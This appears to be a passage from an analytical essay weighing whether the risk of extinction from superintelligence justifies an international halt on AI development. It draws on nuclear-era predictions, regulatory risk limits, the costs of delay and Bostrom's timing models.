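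If the risk is too uncertain for anyone to show that it is 50%, it is also too uncertain for anyone to show that it is 0.1%, so the argument from uncertainty can't establish that a halt is unnecessary. The argument about legitimacy has a similar weakness, because companies that build superintelligence would impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and those people could also ask for a justification they can accept.

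The critique is hard to answer as an argument against precise figures, though, and it weakens the conditional claim more than the case for taking AI risk seriously. The risk can still be too high to ignore if the estimate is off by a factor of five, but an error that large would usually undermine the claim that extinction is more likely than not.

### Using a range instead of a number

Philosophers and statisticians have developed a theory of *imprecise probability*, which represents a person's state of belief as a set of probabilities, often an interval, instead of a single exact figure. If an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture, the chance of drawing red is exactly one third, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. A person who gives that range for black describes their evidence more accurately than one who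 settles on a third.

A range of probabilities can still guide a decision. If one option is better than another at every probability in the range, a person should prefer it and doesn't need the exact figure. Suppose somebody thinks the risk of extinction without an agreement is between 8% and 81%, the range from the earlier illustration. A precaution that is justified whenever the risk is above 1% is then worth taking. But the range doesn't settle whether to take a measure that is justified only above 50%, or whether extinction is more likely than not without an agreement.

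When different probabilities within the range favor different options, people need a further rule for choosing between them. A cautious person might judge each option by its worst expected result within the range. Someone else might use a probability from the middle, but that means relying on a single number again. A range from 0 to 100% gives almost no guidance, so people still have to defend narrower limits, which can be as hard as defending one figure.

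The philosopher Adam Elga raised a sharper objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose a person is offered two bets, one just after the other. The first pays $15 if an event does not happen and costs $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But a person who puts the event's probability anywhere from 10 to 80% can find, for each bet, a probability in that range that makes it look bad. Their beliefs therefore seem to allow them to refuse both bets and give up the guaranteed $5. Defenders of probability ranges answer that a sensible person would consider the two bets together. The objection is still a useful warning for governments, which make many decisions about AI one at a time and could reject each of several measures that would be plainly worthwhile as a group.

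### When nuclear war seemed certain

Eminent people have claimed before that only a sweeping international agreement could prevent catastrophe. The closest precedent is the argument about nuclear weapons after 1945.

Albert Einstein wrote in *The Atlantic* in November 1945 that war was bound to come as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, though he did not say when. He wanted a world government. He thought an atomic war might kill perhaps two thirds of humanity, but he did not expect extinction.

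The philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in *The Future of Mankind*, an essay in his 1950 book *Unpopular Essays*, that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after an enormous loss of life, or a single government would control all the major weapons of war.

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, was even more definite. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to American scientists in December 1960, he said that countries could restrict nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop tests, and accept the risk that inspectors might miss some cheating. Otherwise, the arms race would accelerate and more countries would join it. In that case, he predicted, China and several others would have bombs within six years. He added,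 "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." Snow called this a certainty and said that a sane person choosing between a risk and a certainty would not hesitate.

Supporters of a halt on AI make much the same argument about imperfect verification, so it is worth asking exactly how these predictions failed.

Russell's prediction failed most clearly. The century ended with no world government, no collapse and billions of people alive. His exception for the unforeseeable doesn't apply, because nothing that strange happened. Rival states kept deterring one another and made some limited agreements, a possibility Russell had left off his list.

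Snow's case is less clear because he was predicting what would happen without an agreement on tests, and three governments signed one in 1963. But that treaty allowed underground testing, and the arms race accelerated as he feared. China tested a bomb in 1964, within the six years he had predicted. Most of what he expected without an agreement therefore happened anyway, except that no bombs went off outside tests.

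Both men went wrong by treating partial success as failure. They overlooked how deterrence, a hotline, treaties with large gaps and plain luck could help avert disaster without full control. The conditional claim could be wrong for the same reason if it ignores sabotage, companies pacing their own development and weak agreements. But nuclear deterrence works because the leaders who control the weapons want to stay alive. It could discourage those leaders from building superintelligence. It would be much less useful against a superintelligence that already existed and had nothing to fear from them.

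### What survival proves

The absence of a nuclear war shows that war was not certain, but the danger may still have been large. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his close adviser Theodore Sorensen. During the crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, is widely credited with stopping him. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

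A simple calculation shows how much we can learn from the absence of nuclear war so far. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been the same every year since, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be as follows.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |
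| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The absence of nuclear war is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5% or more, and so against predictions as confident as Snow's, but only weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1%. At 1% a year, a nuclear war becomes more likely than not within 69 years. Someone who said in 1949 that war was more likely than not by 2018 may therefore have judged the odds correctly, even though no war came. Likewise, if coordination on AI fails and humanity survives, survival alone will not refute a claim that the risk of extinction was 60%.

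Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction in the history books has failed. This would be true whether the people who made them were foolish or had correctly judged that the risk was high. A long list of failed predictions is therefore weaker evidence against a new one than it seems.

This excuse doesn't cover everyone. Snow predicted that some bombs would go off, which many people would have survived, and one of Russell's two disasters would also have left survivors. Even when the prediction is extinction, survival is some evidence against it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people who have survived a supposedly deadly danger should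 lower their estimate of how deadly it was, though philosophers disagree about how much.

Some predictions of doom may also have failed because people acted on them. Fear of nuclear war, for example, may have helped to produce the test ban and the hotline. This can't explain every failed prediction, since Russell's world government never came. But a warning about what will happen "unless we act" is partly meant to prevent that outcome, so counting failed predictions is a poor way to judge such warnings. It is better to check whether the events that should have preceded the disaster happened, as several did in Snow's case.

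### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who think AI is likely to kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it. A survey of safety leaders therefore overrepresents such people, and its median estimate of 25% would be high even if the arguments for the risk were weak. Many of the safety leaders also read the same essays and know one another, so their 59 answers are much weaker evidence than 59 independent opinions would be.

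Selection affects AI researchers too, but in the other direction. People convinced that AI research leads to extinction have a reason to leave the field or never enter it, and those who stay have a reason to think well of their work. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right, since they know the research, but a halt would also put them out of work.

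Financial interests give people reasons both to exaggerate the risk of extinction and to play it down. Safety organisations raise funds more easily when people are afraid. AI companies can benefit from talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, but they could lose a great deal if governments took the talk seriously. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, though a slowdown might also protect their employers' lead. The statement gives no probabilities, but people rarely ask for limits on their own industry if they think its dangers are imaginary.

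Concern for reputation can also affect estimates. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about answering an earlier survey honestly, because it meant giving 65% to outcomes that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%. The pressure there was to give a lower number, though at an organisation that exists to warn of extinction it may well be to give a higher one. Superforecasters are tempted to give low estimates because they earn their reputations on short-term questions, where the safest prediction is usually that nothing dramatic will happen. No forecaster can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, since nobody would be alive to do it.

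Motives of this kind are a reason to look harder at an argument, but they can't show that it is wrong. An estimate is more informative when it goes against the motives of the person giving it, as when someone who would profit from a low estimate gives a high one, or someone who has spent years working on the danger gives a low one.

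## How sure one must be before acting

A government could think extinction unlikely and still have good reason to seek an agreement, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, though most alarms are false. Scher and colleagues base the case for their draft treaty on a 10% risk, not on MIRI's much higher figure. They write that accepting even that is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". Governments routinely take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

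The examples in the table come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) and *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of American reactor safety.

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Failure that stops an American airliner from flying and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
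| Large-scale core melt at an American reactor (1983 objective) | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Large release of radioactive material from an American reactor (guideline proposed in 1986) | 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
| Death of a member of the public from a British nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year |

A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, which is 100 times the limit for a reactor core melt and 10,000 times the limit for a large release. If the 10% is spread over a century, the risk is about 0.1% a year, still 10 times the core melt limit and 1,000 times the large release limit.

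The comparison is inexact. As Koessler and colleagues note, a regulator can reasonably allow more risk from an activity with greater benefits, and superintelligence might bring very large ones. Few regulators seem to have set their limits by weighing costs against benefits. Most copied another industry or country, and the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Still, no regulator in either source accepts a risk near 1% a year for a disaster even a small fraction as large as human extinction.

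The 10% argument is therefore a strong objection to building superintelligence now. It is a weaker argument for any particular treaty, because a treaty might not remove much of the risk. The case for a treaty depends on how much it would lower the risk, weighed against its drawbacks. An agreement that lowers the risk from 10% to 5% does more good than one that lowers it from 60% to 59%.

### The price of a ten-year delay

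One drawback of delay is that people die of diseases that more advanced AI might have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If AI advances would have prevented a fifth of those deaths, a ten-year delay leads to 120 million additional deaths, or 1.5% of a world population of 8 billion. Extinction would kill all 8 billion, so weighed against these deaths alone, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. The threshold is almost the same with the latest figures from Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, which are 63 million deaths and 8.2 billion people.

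The fifth is a guess, but the loss from each year of delay would be at most about 0.75 points, even if AI would have prevented every death from the first day.

| Assumptions | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| Ten years, AI would prevent a fifth of deaths | 1.5 points |
| Ten years, all deaths | 7.5 points |
| Twenty years, a fifth of deaths | 3 points |
| Twenty years, all deaths | 15 points |
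| Ten years, a fifth of deaths, counting 1,000 years of future births | 0.09 points |
| Ten years, a fifth of deaths, plus a 2% risk of permanent tyranny | 2.5 points |
| The same, counting future births | 1.1 points |

A fifth may be too high for a halt like the one in the draft treaty, which would let people keep using existing AI and developing narrow systems for drug discovery. New medicines also need long clinical trials. And the lost benefits would have arrived only if superintelligence had gone well, so if building it without an agreement carried a 50% risk of extinction, the expected loss from delay would be half as large.

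The calculation also counts all deaths equally. If a cure would give the average patient ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, counting years of life instead of lives cuts the 1.5 points to under 0.4. This correction disappears if AI could stop ageing, because patients who died during the delay would then lose centuries of life, as would people killed by extinction.

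The estimates by Lifland and Greenblatt imply an extinction risk of about 16% without an agreement and 7% with one. If the agreement causes the whole difference, it lowers the risk by 9 percentage points. The slowdown takes about five years longer than a full-speed race, and that delay would offset at most 3.75 points of the gain. A superforecaster who puts the total risk at 0.38% gets the opposite result. Even an agreement that removed all of that risk would justify a ten-year delay only if AI would have prevented fewer than about one death in twenty.

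Counting future generations changes the answer more than any other input. About 132 million babies are born each year. If extinction prevented 1,000 years of births at that rate, the total loss, including people alive today, would be about 140 billion lives. The 120 million lives lost to delay would be less than a thousandth of that. Some philosophers reject counting people who would never be born because, they argue, a person who never exists has lost nothing.

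The enforcement an agreement needs could help a government take permanent control of the world. The table is based on the assumptions that the agreement adds a 2% chance of this and that such a tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. Together, these add one percentage point to the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the agreement. Counting future generations hardly shrinks that point, because they would live under the tyranny too. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, the deaths during a delay matter very little, so the choice is largely between a risk of extinction and a risk of tyranny. A race might also end in tyranny, as the treaty's drafters argue. If a race is more likely to do so than the agreement, the risk of tyranny favours the agreement.

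### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026) makes the most developed argument against a long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people now alive and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have dangerous surgery. The patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe. He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by arguing that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

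His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%.

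This figure depends on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40, though few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot. Bostrom allows for this with a standard formula from economics in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. With the level of risk aversion he takes from health research (0.26), the limit falls only to about 93%. With a much stronger aversion (0.8), it would be about 51%.

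The more useful question is how long to wait if waiting makes AI safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people should launch superintelligence once the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it and *r* is the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting pays for as long as it removes more risk than it costs in deaths. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula says to launch at a risk of about 19%. Starting from 20%, that means a wait of eight months. Starting from 50%, it means about nine years.

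However, Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5% a year, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is about 0.8%, since most people alive are far from old age. In his model, about 22% of the world's people therefore die in the first ten years, when the true figure would be nearer 8%. If the actual rate is used in the same formula, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about eleven years to fall that far, or slightly less if one allows for the population getting older. So even if only people now alive count, and superintelligence would let them live for centuries, a risk of 20% can justify a delay of about a decade.

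In Bostrom's fuller models, the best policy is usually to move quickly until developers have a system capable enough to become superintelligent, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest at that point, because researchers can study the real system. Scher's group would stop much earlier, because they think a dangerous model is far harder to police once it exists. Their early halt would waste time if Bostrom is right about when research is most productive, but if they are right about policing, a halt as late as his may be impossible to enforce.

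The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In the forum version of the paper, he adds that he left out the perspective that prioritises reducing existential risk, which a full judgment would have to include. His earlier work found that, from that perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make survival more likely.

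### Whether precaution favours delay

Many people would rather appeal to the precautionary principle than calculate with invented numbers. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists and campaigners drew up a stronger version at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Applied to AI, this version would require companies to show that superintelligence is safe before they build it.

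The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Someone who demanded proof of safety from both sides could neither build superintelligence nor ban it, because a ban also threatens serious and irreversible harm. Patients would die waiting for cures, enforcement could start a war, and humanity would face other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, without help from more advanced AI.

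The Rio version avoids this objection because it requires only *cost-effective* measures, but then one must again compare costs. Another approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule can't decide between halting and continuing, because the worst outcome of both is extinction. Even under a halt, a secret project could build superintelligence. To prefer the halt, one has to argue that it makes extinction less likely.

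Only the principle's point about reversibility still holds. If a halt turns out to be unnecessary, governments can end it and get most of AI's benefits later, though people who died in the meantime will have missed them. If governments fail to halt and humanity goes extinct, nobody can correct the mistake. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a wider margin of safety where the possible harm is larger and harder to undo. This reasoning supports a halt that governments can actually end, but gives much less support to one that might become a permanent ban. Bostrom considers that a particular danger of a strict worldwide agreement.

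Regulators have also acted without good estimates. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for calculating the risk of an accident at an ordinary American power reactor until 1975, when many reactors were already running. Officials had instead made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several independent layers of protection. This approach is harder to apply to AI because nobody yet knows which layers would work against a superintelligence.

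### Small chances of vast losses

Nobody could measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, yet if the possible loss is large enough, even so small a change can seem to justify anything. Suppose humanity could last another million years at today's birth rate. Extinction would then prevent about 132 trillion births, and lowering its probability by one in a million would outweigh the 120 million lives lost to a ten-year delay. An opponent could just as easily assert that the treaty *raises* the risk by the same amount.

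Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger talks the mathematician Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the stranger will pay, the stranger can make up for it by promising a larger reward.

Safety rules can have the same problem. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear limit under which the allowed probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths. The yearly limit is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Extended to 8 billion deaths, it would be about one in 60 sextillion (a 6 followed by 22 zeros). No government could show that anything it did met that standard.

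Very small probabilities add up, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of ignoring them. A government that approved a million projects, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, would face a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

The worry is a good objection to someone who thinks the risk from AI is minute and relies on trillions of future people to make it matter, but a weak objection to the usual case for an agreement. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is not tiny, and an agreement that removed a third of that risk would pass the 1.5-point test even without counting future people.

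### When the level of risk matters

The level of risk still matters, because an agreement can't remove more risk than there is. It matters more when measures have larger downsides or are less effective. If a measure removes a share *k* of the risk and its downsides are as bad as raising the risk of extinction by *c* percentage points, it is worth taking only when the risk exceeds *c*/*k*. The figures below are invented, apart from the 1.5 points for a ten-year delay.

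| Measure | Share of risk removed | Cost in points | Risk must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year halt | Half | 1.5 | 3% |
| Ten-year halt, with a 5% chance that enforcement starts a war that kills 3 billion people | Half | 3.4 | 7% |
| The same, with a 50% chance of such a war | Half | 20 | 40% |
| One country stops alone | A twentieth | 1 | 20% |

If the risk of extinction is 10%, the halt is worth having, and so is enforcement that carries a small risk of war. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would not be worth it if that were as likely as not to start a war. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 60% could consistently support even that. Disagreement about whether extinction is more likely than not therefore matters most for the harshest forms of enforcement, and very little for inspections or an incident hotline.

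The level also affects the choice between slowing down and stopping. Amodei prefers slowing down, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A formal rule, such as a treaty requiring a halt once the estimated risk passed 5%, would tempt companies to produce an estimate of 4%. For now, Koessler and colleagues would base decisions mainly on a system's abilities, which are easier to test than risk, and use risk limits to help decide which abilities should trigger action.

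A country needs to believe the danger is much greater to justify pausing alone than to justify pausing together with its rivals. In the winner-takes-all race that Roussel and colleagues model, catastrophe has to be about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good to justify a joint pause, and about 8.9 times as bad to justify pausing alone. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner takes everything but the outcome is twice as uncertain, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A government that doubts it would win, or doubts that winning would bring dominance, can therefore justify pausing alone even if it believes the danger is much smaller.
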